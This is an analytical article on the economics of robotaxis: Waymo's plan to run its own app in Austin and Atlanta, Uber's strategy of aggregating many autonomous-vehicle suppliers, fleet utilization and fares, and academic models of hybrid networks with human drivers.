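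If Waymo's app attracts fewer riders than Uber's, Waymo could lose more on idle cars than it saves on Uber's share of the fare. Waymo owns its cars, so it pays for them even when they have no riders. Frank McCleary, a partner at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, told Smart Cities Dive that a robotaxi fleet takes a lot of capital, whereas Uber and Lyft drivers pay for their own cars.

Waymo has not answered this objection directly for Austin and Atlanta. It would probably say that people will seek out the company they trust. When an interviewer at Stanford named Tesla, Uber and Zoox as competitors and asked why Waymo would win, Mawakana replied that "riders are going to choose" and that Waymo would have to keep earning their trust every day.

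The partnership with Uber may have made that easier. Waymo has used its partnerships with Uber and Lyft to familiarize riders with driverless cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. By January 2028, people in Austin will have been taking Waymos for almost three years and people in Atlanta for two and a half, so Waymo won't have to introduce them to robotaxis as it did riders in Phoenix. Some visitors will also already use Waymo's app at home, though they are unlikely to fill the cars on an ordinary weekday.

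Waymo can also look for work outside its own app. In Phoenix, its cars carry public transport passengers through a partnership with Via and make deliveries for DoorDash, according to The Next Web. Jobs like these could fill some of the quiet hours if they come at the right times of day. Waymo's results in cities where it already competes with Uber are better evidence of whether it can attract enough riders.

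Trust is a weaker argument for Waymo's own app when the cars can't run. The Next Web's article on Nashville reported that Waymo had recently paused service in five cities after its cars repeatedly drove into floodwater. In November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, including Austin, after California barred its cars from freeways, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). During a full pause, Uber can send a human driver, but a Waymo-only app can't offer any rides. Riders who have to switch to Uber for a week may not return to Waymo's app.

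Waymo doesn't seem to be relying on trust alone. In Nashville, it had its own app and a well-known name but still arranged for Lyft to bring it more riders.

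## Uber's case for one app with many robotaxi suppliers

Waymo's deal with Lyft in Nashville suggests that even the leading robotaxi company wants help finding riders. Uber is betting that every robotaxi company will want that help. It expects many companies to build good self-driving systems, and it wants to be the app they all use to sell rides.

On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 5 August, Khosrowshahi compared robotaxis with foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots. He said that a few years ago many people expected a single model to win, but several companies built leading models and others released models that anyone can download. He expects the same of self-driving systems, which he called "physical AI". He pointed to one week's news: Nvidia had released a downloadable driving model called Alpamayo, the British start-up Wayve had received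 a UK permit, and Zoox had won approval to expand.

If he is right, driving well will no longer set one company apart, and finding enough work for the cars will matter more. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, treats driving well and finding enough work as separate problems that every robotaxi company has to solve.

To open in a new city, a company with fifty working robotaxis has to rent a depot, install chargers, hire people to clean and repair the cars, satisfy local officials and persuade the public to download an app. Some of this costs nearly as much for fifty cars as for two hundred. Uber already has riders and staff there, and it can share a depot among several suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, 215 million people a month used its services, according to secwatch.observer, which a small supplier could hardly match. Waymo needs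 Uber less because it can spread its costs over about 4,000 cars.

Having several suppliers would also give Uber more bargaining power. Khosrowshahi told analysts that Uber had time to develop its other partnerships and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning good terms for Uber. If Uber can send a rider in any of several companies' cars, it can ask each company for a larger share of the fare. That gives a leading supplier such as Waymo a reason to stay away, since joining would help build a market in which its own cars were easier to replace.

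### What Khosrowshahi has said about Waymo

On the August call, an analyst asked about the press reports on Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" with "a terrific product", and said the companies still worked well together on the ground. He said Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner".

He expected to keep operating with Waymo in both cities "next year", but the contract already covers all of 2027. He made no forecast for 2028, when Uber's exclusivity ends.

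Khosrowshahi then argued that Uber could wait. He said robotaxis were providing hundreds of thousands of trips a week, equal to less than 0.5% of Uber's roughly 300 million. His figures are about right, since Uber's 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter average about 315 million a week. But Uber's total includes food deliveries and trips in countries that have no robotaxis. Waymo's share of rides in central San Francisco, which must be far higher than 0.5%, would give investors a better idea of what might happen elsewhere.

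Uber reported that its trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where Waymo has its own app, grew faster in the second quarter than in the first, and that its "category position" there was stronger than a year earlier. Uber has evidently been able to grow alongside Waymo's app in those cities.

Waymo may not be the reason, though. On the same call, Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said the company was reinvesting its insurance savings in the market, particularly in California, and that growth there had clearly picked up as a result. The football World Cup had also helped Uber's US business that quarter. And Waymo still has only a few thousand cars, so Uber's growth so far is weak evidence of how it would do alongside a fleet ten times larger.

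Krishnamurthy gave a better reason to think Uber has time. Uber's 20 largest US cities bring in only 30% of its US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits, and robotaxi companies are likely to reach the thousands of smaller cities and suburbs last.

In response to Mawakana's November interview, Uber promised to keep offering Waymo's cars while the agreement lasted, but did not address her complaint about the odds of getting one. However, on the third-quarter earnings call, held the day Bloomberg reported the interview, Khosrowshahi said Uber would add a dedicated option for robotaxis "as availability and reliability improve", according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026).

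That option would remove much of the "crapshoot". In Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo is the only robotaxi company on Uber, a rider who chose it would get either a Waymo or no ride. Once Uber added a second supplier, the rider would be sure of a driverless car but might not know whose. The option would not fix a shortage of cars, and Khosrowshahi gave no date for it.

### What Uber is buying

Khosrowshahi said in August that Uber expected to commit "over $10 billion of capital over the coming years" to robotaxis, in prepared remarks quoted in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). Uber can afford this, as its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, passed $10 billion in the year to June. Waymo raised more than $10 billion in February 2026.

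Krishnamurthy said Uber buys shares in companies that develop self-driving systems, usually with the payments tied to milestones. In return, it learns their plans early and gets priority access to their cars when they are ready. He also said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors. Some of those investors would probably have put money in anyway, but a promise of riders from Uber must make a young robotaxi company easier to fund.

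Uber also spends money on ground operations for the cars, including depots, the land for them and the staff to run them. Carmakers want committed buyers before they tool up to build robotaxis, so Uber makes purchase commitments. Krishnamurthy put these at about 120,000 vehicles, for delivery over the next few years.

Uber sells services to robotaxi companies under the name Uber Autonomous Solutions. It has also set up AV Labs, a unit that is putting hundreds of sensor-equipped cars on the road to record the situations that ride-hailing cars encounter. Khosrowshahi said the industry was moving from hand-written driving rules to "end-to-end" models, which learn to drive from huge amounts of data. Each company now has to collect its own examples of rare events, but Uber plans to collect one set and share it with all its partners.

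AV Labs fits the strategy well because Uber benefits if weaker suppliers catch up with Waymo. It is uncertain how much the recordings will help. They can shorten a partner's training, but the partner still has to show that its own car, with its own sensors, drives safely.

### What runs today and what Uber has promised

Uber has more than 30 autonomous partners, but Technopolis News points out that these include makers of delivery robots and drones, and that some partners have yet to start commercial service. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) puts the number of robotaxi makers at "more than a dozen".

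The table lists the main ones. The planned dates come from Khosrowshahi's August remarks and a list S&P Global (2026) published in April. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* is the source for the Stellantis order. A safety operator is a person who sits in the car, ready to take over.

| Partner | Cities on Uber | Stage, and number of cars where known |
|---|---|---|
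| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | Public rides since 2025, no safety operator; about 400 cars in June 2026 |
| Zoox | Las Vegas; Los Angeles in 2027 | Public rides in Las Vegas since 16 November 2026, no safety operator |
| Motional, owned by Hyundai | Las Vegas | Public rides, no safety operator; a permit for up to 1,000 cars covers Motional and Zoox together |
| Nuro, with cars from Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Tests without a safety operator since November 2026; public rides due in early 2027 |
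| Wayve | London; Tokyo, with Nissan | Planned for 2026 |
| Baidu | London | Planned for 2026 |
| Pony.ai, with Verne | Zagreb | Planned for 2026 |
| WeRide | Madrid | Planned for 2026 |
| Volkswagen | Los Angeles first | Planned |
| Nvidia, with several carmakers | Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027; 28 cities by 2028 | Planned; Stellantis to supply an initial 5,000 cars |
| Rivian | "Perhaps" San Francisco and Miami in 2028 | Planned |

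Las Vegas is the most useful place to watch because, according to Khosrowshahi, it is the first US city where Uber's riders can get cars from two fully driverless suppliers. Both fleets are small so far. Riders can't choose a Zoox, but Uber may match them with one at no extra charge, much as it does with Waymos in Austin. Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026) reported that the Zoox service covers parts of the city, including the Strip and downtown.

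Zoox has kept its own app, and Uber doesn't maintain Zoox's cars in Las Vegas, though it does maintain cars for other partners. Zoox can reach Uber's riders without giving up its own, which is in effect what Waymo wants in Austin and Atlanta. So Uber will accept such terms, at least from a company it is keen to sign.

Uber, Nuro and Lucid had expected to open their Bay Area service to the public in 2026 but now plan to do so in the first quarter of 2027. Nuro began testing Lucid's Gravity there and in Houston in December 2025, with a safety operator in every car. It then tested without one on a closed course, and California gave it a permit for driverless tests on public roads in May 2026. The first such tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). Uber's employees will ride before the public does.

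That delay makes it harder for Uber to reach its target number of cities. In November 2025 Uber had robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh, and expected to be in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, TipRanks reported. By April it had raised the target to at least 15. In August it had robotaxis in seven cities, and Khosrowshahi told analysts that Uber was on track for 15, though he was more cautious in his prepared remarks that day, writing "as many as 15".

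Uber needed to add eight cities to its existing seven in under five months to reach 15. Khosrowshahi named five places on the call: the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. S&P Global's list adds Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid and Zurich. Without the Bay Area, that leaves eight. Unless Uber opened somewhere else, it would reach 15 only if all eight opened by 31 December and none was already among the seven. It looks likely to miss the target. Reaching 15 would also mean less than it seems to, because Khosrowshahi counts cities where the cars still carry a safety operator.

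In November Khosrowshahi gave a target of about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). He presumably meant the end of 2027, since the start of that year comes immediately after the first deadline.

More than half of the 700 cars are probably Waymos, since Waymo already had about 400 in Austin and Atlanta in June. That would leave roughly 300 from Uber's other suppliers worldwide, or fewer if Waymo has added cars since. Khosrowshahi says Uber must not depend on one partner, but it still depends on Waymo for fully driverless cars.

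If Uber meets its next target of 2,000 cars on the app and Waymo still supplies only 400, Waymo's share would fall to a fifth shortly before the contract expires. Uber's total would still be half the size of Waymo's current fleet.

The longer-range numbers deserve more caution. S&P Global wrote in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2027, fifty times the target Khosrowshahi gave seven months later. S&P Global may have shortened the plan's timeline, since Krishnamurthy spoke of delivering 120,000 cars over several years. Either way, the purchase commitments are a poor guide to how many robotaxis will be available to riders in 2027.

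### How far robotaxis resemble AI models

Khosrowshahi's comparison is partly right. Several companies can now run driverless cars. Six had permission to test them in California by 2026, and Zoox and Motional carry paying riders in Las Vegas. Nvidia's downloadable model also gives newcomers a starting point that Waymo never had.

Vehicle costs are falling too. Khosrowshahi said the Lucid could cost $70,000 to $80,000, and Waymo's new van is much cheaper to produce than its Jaguars. Cheaper cars make it easier for a second or third company to enter a city.

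Self-driving systems spread more slowly than AI models, which weakens the comparison. A company can offer a new AI model in most of the world within days of finishing it, and customers can switch to a rival's in minutes. Nuro will have spent more than a year getting from its first supervised tests of the Gravity to public rides in one region. A robotaxi company also needs cars, depots and often permits for each place it enters. Ten good self-driving systems worldwide would not help Uber in Austin if only one of them had cars there.

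Building a safety record also takes time. People will try a chatbot that makes more mistakes than the leading one, particularly if it is cheap, but a robotaxi that makes more mistakes can kill somebody, as Uber's own test car did in Tempe in 2018. Regulators may then take it off the road. A robotaxi therefore has to meet a much higher standard to be good enough, and fewer companies may meet it.

Khosrowshahi accepts that robotaxis are physical, regulated and slow to spread. He draws the opposite conclusion, that the difficulty of opening in each city makes Uber's local network more valuable. He is right about that for companies that are short of money or staff. But the same difficulty limits how many suppliers Uber will have in any one city, and without several suppliers it can't make them compete. (Uber is also seeking help from the law, by lobbying for rules that would make robotaxis share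 a platform with human drivers, as Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, reported.)

On the August call, he also compared Uber to Google. He said Google came late to AI search but its brand and reach made it a winner, and that Uber's would do the same. However, Google also built leading AI models of its own, whereas Uber sold its self-driving programme in 2020. Waymo, which Google's parent owns, most resembles Google here because it has both the technology and an app.

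The AI industry doesn't much support the case for aggregators, either. The best-known AI companies reach many of their users through their own apps, so a market can have several good suppliers without any of them needing an aggregator to find customers.

Uber's argument depends on how many companies can offer comparable robotaxis in the same city at the same time. It will look much stronger if Las Vegas gets two or three large fleets that riders treat as interchangeable. But if Waymo stays several years ahead in most cities, Uber will lack the robotaxi that riders ask for, even with plenty of other partners.

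### Who will pay for the cars

An aggregator like Uber does best when others own the cars. Uber has grown this way with human drivers, and Waymo supplies its own cars in Austin and Atlanta. Investors call this model "asset-light" because Uber can add rides without buying vehicles that lose value.

Martin Szumski (2026), who follows Uber for the investment research firm Morningstar, wrote in *Uber Earnings* on 4 November that Waymo's habit of entering new US cities alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself and hold them on its balance sheet. Waymo has a rich parent and billions from investors. Many of Uber's other partners are much smaller, so if Uber wants a few thousand of their cars quickly, it may have to pay for them.

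Uber was short of drivers in some countries, partly because of high fuel prices. He also wrote that he worried that if the shortage lasts, Uber may have to add robotaxis faster than it would choose to, at a worse profit per trip.

In August, Krishnamurthy said Uber's spending was meant to get the industry started, and that Uber was working with outside financial firms on ways for them to fund the cars. In November, he said Uber would apply strict criteria to its robotaxi investments, as it does to the rest of its business.

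Uber will need the outside money. At the price Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid, 120,000 cars would cost between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. That is most of the $10 billion budget, which also has to pay for depots and stakes in partners. Some of the cars will be cheaper, but Uber evidently doesn't plan to buy them all.

If outside owners held the cars, they would be off Uber's accounts, but Uber might still bear the risk. The owners will want some assurance that the cars will earn enough to cover their costs, and Uber is the obvious company to provide it. If Uber guarantees a minimum income and the robotaxis arrive late or attract too few riders, it will lose money on cars it doesn't own. Neither Krishnamurthy nor Khosrowshahi has said what Uber would guarantee.

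Another risk is that a supplier may not deliver. On the August call, an analyst asked whether the carmaker Lucid, which has a new chief executive and is cutting costs, could deliver what it had promised. Khosrowshahi said the order was strategic for Lucid and that its backer, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, was a patient investor. The fund is also a large investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board. This makes Lucid less likely to abandon the project, but the cars could still arrive late.

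Szumski's objection applies best to partners like Nuro, which need somebody else to buy the cars. Zoox, by contrast, is owned by Amazon and builds and maintains its own cars, so Uber only has to send it riders, which is the asset-light arrangement Szumski prefers. But a supplier that can pay for its own cars and already has an app can also leave Uber when a contract ends, as Waymo did in Phoenix.

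## Whether a shared network keeps robotaxis busier

Since Waymo can leave, Uber has to offer it something that Waymo's own app can't, and that is mainly busier cars. A robotaxi costs its owner money whether or not anyone is riding in it, because it loses value, takes up space at a depot and needs staff on call. The more trips it makes, the less of that cost each trip has to cover.

Robotaxis are hard to keep busy because demand varies widely. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of a Saturday's, and demand in the quietest part of the day is about 5% of the week's peak, according to Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026). Human drivers adjust on their own. They "know when they can make the most money", McCleary told Smart Cities Dive, and they can deliver food or parcels the rest of the time. A robotaxi's owner, however, has already paid for the car even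 when it sits idle.

In 2024, Khosrowshahi based his case for a hybrid network on this problem, and Uber (2026) repeats the argument in a policy paper on the move to AVs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose riders in a city want 40 trips an hour for 20 hours of the day and 100 trips an hour for the other four, for a total of 1,200 trips a day. Each car can serve two trips an hour and costs $120 a day to keep.

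A company that wants to serve everyone through a robotaxi-only app needs 50 cars at the peak but only 20 during the other 20 hours of the day. On a hybrid network, it can supply just 20 cars and leave the rest of the peak demand to human drivers.

| | Robotaxi-only app | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 50 | 20 |
| Trips a day by robotaxi | 1,200 | 960 |
| Trips a day by human drivers | 0 | 240 |
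| Trips per robotaxi per day | 24 | 48 |
| Cost of the car per trip | $5.00 | $2.50 |

The hybrid network saves $2.50 a trip, but Uber takes a commission. On a $15 fare, a commission of about 17% would cancel the saving.

That break-even figure compares profit per trip, but the answer changes if the company cares about total profit. With 50 cars and its own app, it takes $18,000 a day in fares and spends $6,000 on cars, which leaves $12,000. With 20 cars on a hybrid network that charged no commission, it would take $14,400 and spend $2,400, which also leaves $12,000. The 30 extra cars add no profit because each costs $120 and brings in $120 from eight trips at the peak. A company that could afford 50 cars would therefore make less on the hybrid network than with its own app if the network charged any commission.

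A company short of cars would look at profit per car instead. Each car makes a profit of $240 a day on the robotaxi-only app and $600 on the hybrid network before commission. The two would be equal if Uber took half of every fare.

This may explain why Waymo's view of Uber has changed. In 2024 Waymo had few cars to spare, so it was worth paying Uber a large commission to keep each one very busy. Now Waymo has about 4,000 cars and is buying cheaper ones, so keeping each one that busy may be worth less.

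The saving also depends on the size of the fleet. If the robotaxi-only app had 20 cars, each would also make 48 trips, and the company would keep the whole fare. But it would turn away 60 of every 100 riders at the peak, and some of them would stop using the app. If the company put 50 cars on the hybrid network, they would average no more than 24 trips each, because the city would have no more riders in the quiet hours. Uber lets the company run a small fleet without turning riders away at the busiest times.

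### What the example leaves out

If charging and cleaning take four hours a day per car, each of the 20 cars on the hybrid network loses four hours of work and makes 40 trips, at a cost of $3.00 a trip. The 50 cars on the robotaxi-only app lose no working time, because they can be charged and cleaned when they would otherwise be idle. The hybrid network's saving therefore falls to $2.00 a trip, which a 13% commission cancels.

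Demand in the example's quiet hours is also much higher than in Austin's. If demand fell to 5% of the peak, riders would want five trips an hour, enough work for three cars. Even a small fleet on Uber must have idle cars late at night, and no real fleet is likely to get near 48 trips a day.

Empty driving adds to the cost under any arrangement. Researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated 1,700 robotaxis making 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, as Hubbard (2026), in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, reported. When the cars could not wait at the kerb between trips, they circled, and the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or about 332 per car. Hubbard wrote that letting them wait cut the distance by nearly 60%. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, instead described a 60% increase from banning it, which would make the cut about 38%. Either way, the distance is large, and a company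 with more idle cars has more of them to park. (Waymo suggested the study but gave the researchers no data.)

The example holds waits and prices fixed, which probably overstates the hybrid network's advantage, because spare cars can be useful. The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that they could cut a rider's wait from eight minutes to four, or that a robotaxi company could fill them with cheap "happy hour" fares.

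Waymo already seems to vary its fares this way in San Francisco. According to Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits*, its fares rise more at rush hour than Uber's and Lyft's, and in the early morning they are lower than fares for human-driven rides. The paper comes from the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, and Lyft helped fund it. Such fares shift some riders to off-peak hours, so a robotaxi-only app could manage with fewer than 50 cars.

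The $120 is also a guess, because Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs. *Booking.com of robotaxi*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the price of a robotaxi at $50,000 to $175,000. If a car lasts five years, that is $27 to $96 a day before charging, cleaning and insurance. Cheaper cars weaken Uber's case because idle time then costs less. At $60 per car per day, a commission of about 8% would cancel the saving.

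### How many trips the cars make

In May 2025, two months after the Austin launch, Khosrowshahi said that Waymo's cars there were busier than over 99% of Uber's drivers, measured by completed trips per day. By December, Uber's finance chief put the figure at 99.9%, according to an AI-written summary in Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*.

Robotaxis beat nearly every driver's daily total because they work longer hours, which they would also do on Waymo's app. In California in 2019 and 2020, Uber's drivers averaged 15 trips a day and Lyft's 17, over four to five hours of work, according to data that Truslow and Higgins cite. That is at least three trips an hour. A robotaxi that makes 30 trips in 20 hours averages 1.5 an hour, so it is at most half as busy while it is working.

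On Uber's August 2026 earnings call, Khosrowshahi said that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber are often in the "mid to high 20s, low 30s." He was speaking of Uber's partners in general, not only Waymo.

The table compares his range with trips per car calculated from other published totals. Each of the four city figures is the number of daily rides reported in Truslow and Higgins divided by the number of cars.

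| Cars | Trips per car per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, on Uber | About 36 | 3,631 rides a day and about 100 cars, mid-2025 |
| Phoenix, mostly on Waymo's app | About 23 | 9,240 rides a day in June 2025; 400 cars that August |
| San Francisco, on Waymo's app | About 18 | 14,448 rides a day in June 2025; 800 cars that August |
| Los Angeles, on Waymo's app | About 17 | 8,395 rides a day in June 2025; 500 cars that August |
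| Uber's robotaxi partners | Often mid-20s to low 30s | Khosrowshahi, August 2026 |
| Waymo's whole fleet | About 18 | More than 500,000 trips a week and about 4,000 cars, November 2026 |

Uber looks far better on these numbers, but the city figures are shaky. Rides in the four cities add up to 35,714 a day, almost exactly the 250,000 a week that Waymo had announced, so somebody probably divided that total among the cities using estimated shares.

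The market shares that go with them are also hard to believe. Waymo supposedly had 4% of ride-hailing trips in its Austin service area and 20.5% in its San Francisco one, which implies about 91,000 total ride-hailing trips a day in part of Austin and only 70,000 in San Francisco. The dates don't match either, so if Waymo added cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix between June and August, the true figures for June were higher than those in the table.

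In February 2026, Uber estimated that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips per day than those in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on average, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. For the other cities, it relied on filings with California's regulator, third-party data and outside reports. It also said the gap had held steady as it added cars and enlarged the service areas.

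In the same document, Uber estimated that robotaxis in Los Angeles make about half as many trips as those in San Francisco. If both estimates are right, cars on Uber in Austin and Atlanta are only a little busier than Waymos on Waymo's own app in San Francisco. Los Angeles accounts for much of the 30%. (The mid-2025 figures show no such gap between the two Californian cities, so the estimate for Los Angeles may be wrong.)

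Uber says San Francisco is unusually good for robotaxis because it is dense and rich and its trips are short. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a robotaxi-only app can keep cars busy in the right city. It also means part of the difference between Austin and Los Angeles may come from the cities rather than the apps.

Fleet size also complicates the comparison. Uber had few robotaxis among many human drivers, which is where the worked example favours it most. In San Francisco, Waymo had about eight times as many cars and a much larger share of the market. The first hundred cars in a city can take the most convenient trips, so cars added later have to take what is left. Uber has not yet shown that it can keep a thousand robotaxis in one city as busy as it kept a hundred.

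Waymo's 4,000 cars also can't all be carrying passengers. Some are charging or under repair, and others may be waiting to start work in a new city. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo doesn't publish how many are in service. If 1,000 were out of service, the other 3,000 would average about 24 trips a day, close to the bottom of Khosrowshahi's range. Khosrowshahi didn't say whether his range counts every car or only those at work. The weekly total may also be well above 500,000. Four million trips a month, the number in Herger's title, would be about 33 trips a day for each of the 4,000 cars.

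A 40-minute ride also counts as one trip, the same as a ten-minute ride, though it earns more and keeps the car busy for longer. Revenue per car per day would be a better measure. In November 2025 Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that he was "quite confident" of showing that robotaxis earn more per day on Uber than off it, but he gave no figure.

The cars on Uber probably make more trips than the average Waymo, since all these estimates show them doing so. It is much less clear how much of the difference Uber causes.

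### Keeping the human drivers

A network that mixes robotaxis with human drivers needs those drivers at peak hours. Most models of such networks treat robotaxis as committed capacity, which the company pays for in advance, and drivers as flexible capacity, according to a review in *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026). In these models, drivers join when they expect to earn more than they could elsewhere. If Uber gives robotaxis all the work in quiet hours, drivers earn less and some quit, so riders wait longer at the peak. If Uber instead saves some of that work for drivers, robotaxis stand idle.

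The risk of underused robotaxis is a serious problem for Waymo. In *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, Freund and colleagues modelled a platform, a robotaxi supplier and human contractors under four business arrangements. They found this risk in every arrangement except the one with no human drivers. On an open platform, where the supplier and the drivers bring their own vehicles, the loss could be very large compared with having a single company control everything.

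In the worked example, Uber could lose its advantage if it gave drivers half of the trips in the quiet hours. Each of the 20 robotaxis would then make 28 trips a day instead of 48. The car would cost $4.29 a trip, against $5.00 on the robotaxi-only app, and a 5% commission would cancel that saving.

As a remedy, Freund and colleagues also suggest that the platform commit to using the robotaxis a certain amount. They found that with this commitment, the open platform works better than either leasing the robotaxis or running a platform without human drivers. So the value of Uber's network to Waymo may depend on whether the unpublished terms of their contract include a minimum level of use.

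*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) assumes that a platform would use every available human driver before sending a robotaxi, to keep the drivers loyal. In its model, the platform still earns the most by using both drivers and robotaxis when robotaxi costs fall within a certain range. But that platform pays for the robotaxis itself. Under the same rule, a supplier like Waymo would pay for its cars but get only the trips left over by human drivers.

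Uber doesn't seem to have faced this choice yet. It reported in February 2026 that it had more drivers in Austin and Atlanta than a year earlier and that they earned more per hour. Khosrowshahi had described similar growth in November 2025 but said it was too soon to tell whether the robotaxis had caused it. With a few hundred robotaxis in two growing markets, there was probably enough work for both them and the drivers.

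Figures from the data firm Gridwise, which Truslow and Higgins cite, are more mixed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, drivers' trips per hour rose in Austin and Phoenix and fell sharply in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Truslow and Higgins take this as a sign that hybrid networks are better for drivers. But Uber had only a little over a dozen Waymos in Phoenix, so the rise there is weak evidence about the effect of sharing an app with robotaxis. Pay per trip fell in three of the four cities and rose 0.4% in Los Angeles, while it rose 3.5% nationally.

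*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, Gridwise's data showed drivers in Los Angeles working less and earning less overall than before Waymo arrived. If those drivers quit, Uber's service at peak times will suffer, even though Waymo isn't on its app there. Uber therefore has an interest in how many robotaxis work in a city and when, whichever app they use.

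### Waits and fares on each app

The best outside data on fares comes from Obi (2026), a company that compares ride prices. Its data covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026, when Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the area, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The median fare was $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft, TaxiPoint reported.

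Waymo's fares there were about 15% higher than Uber's, a premium of $2.31 that it can't charge on Uber's app. Losing that premium would cancel most of the $2.50 saving in the worked example, even before Uber took a commission.

The premium may not last. It used to be 30% to 40%, and it had nearly disappeared for longer trips by the time of the study, according to Sherwood News. In Los Angeles, Uber estimates that robotaxi fares are about 20% below UberX fares for an equivalent trip. If Austin turned out like Los Angeles, cars on Waymo's own app would make fewer trips and also earn less from each one.

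Waits also depend on the time of day. Sherwood News reported that Waymo's waits in the Bay Area are now often similar to Uber's and Lyft's outside peak hours. Uber says that during peak hours, robotaxi riders in San Francisco wait at least 25% longer on average than its own riders. Both claims fit the argument that a fleet of fixed size runs short when demand is highest.

But Waymos on Uber can be slow too. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found in February 2026 that riders in Austin waited about 30% longer for a Waymo than for one of Uber's human drivers, and that the trips took about 45% longer, according to Truslow and Higgins. The analysts collected this data on what they called a road trip, so they may not have taken many rides.

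Uber also estimates that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta arrive about 25% sooner than those in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Both this and the Jefferies finding could be true, since Uber is comparing robotaxis with other robotaxis. But Uber can send a human driver when no Waymo is close, so its average leaves out many of the riders who would have had the longest waits. On Waymo's app, those riders have to wait for a Waymo, so the average includes them.

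Keeping waits short also makes it harder to keep cars busy. Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* (2026) lists weekly results from that spring in which Waymo's Los Angeles service had the shortest waits of the markets it follows and, one week, almost perfect availability. Uber says the cars also make the fewest trips in Los Angeles, probably because a rider there usually has an idle car nearby. Waymo may accept idle cars for a while to win customers.

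Splitting riders between apps also makes cars drive further to pick people up, because each app has fewer cars and riders to match. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, included this effect in an economic model with a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of human drivers. A shared platform was the only arrangement that guaranteed lower fares than a market without robotaxis in every case they examined. Fares could rise above that level if a single robotaxi supplier ran its own app and drivers responded strongly to changes in pay. The robotaxis would then take riders from the human drivers' app, many drivers would leave, and the remaining service would become sparser and more expensive.

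This is a theoretical model, although Truslow and Higgins describe it as empirical research, and it doesn't measure what happened in any of Waymo's cities. Its case for a shared network is also stronger for riders than for Waymo. A company that owns the only robotaxis in town has little reason to join a shared platform because fares would be lower there.

*Evolution of Ride Services*, by Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh, gives Waymo more reason to worry. It models a ride-hailing company and a robotaxi company that compete on separate apps. In larger markets, the ride-hailing company often ended up with more customers, higher profits and shorter delays, even when its costs were higher. It can attract drivers by taking a smaller commission, while the robotaxi company has to buy cars.

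Tunca explained in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) that when a robotaxi company enters with low fares and a ride-hailing company matches them, more people take rides, waits get longer and both companies earn less. This doesn't hold if robotaxis become far cheaper to run than cars with drivers, which Waymo is counting on.

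### Using both apps

Waymo could also run its own app and send spare cars to Uber, much as it shares its Nashville fleet with Lyft. Say half of the riders in the invented city use Waymo's app and half use Uber. If Waymo's 20 cars served only its own app, together they would make 20 trips an hour in the quiet hours and 40 at the peak, or 28 trips per car per day.

If Waymo offered the idle half of its fleet to Uber in the quiet hours, and Uber used all of it, each car would again make 48 trips a day. Waymo would pay a commission on 400 of its 960 daily trips. At 17%, the commission would be $1,000 a day, compared with $2,400 if every trip came through Uber.

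Uber has good reason to dislike this, because Waymo would offer cars when Uber's drivers were already short of work and take them back when Uber needed them most. Uber could ask for a higher commission or insist on getting some cars at peak times too. The arrangement also has practical problems. For example, a car that takes an Uber rider to the edge of the city may be badly placed for the next request on Waymo's app.

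The overlap between the two apps in early 2028 should allow a much better comparison than any available now, because both will operate in the same cities, with the same weather and events. But Waymo may use separate cars for each app, and it will probably spend heavily on promotions at first. Another robotaxi company might also join Uber. A few months may be too short to separate these effects.

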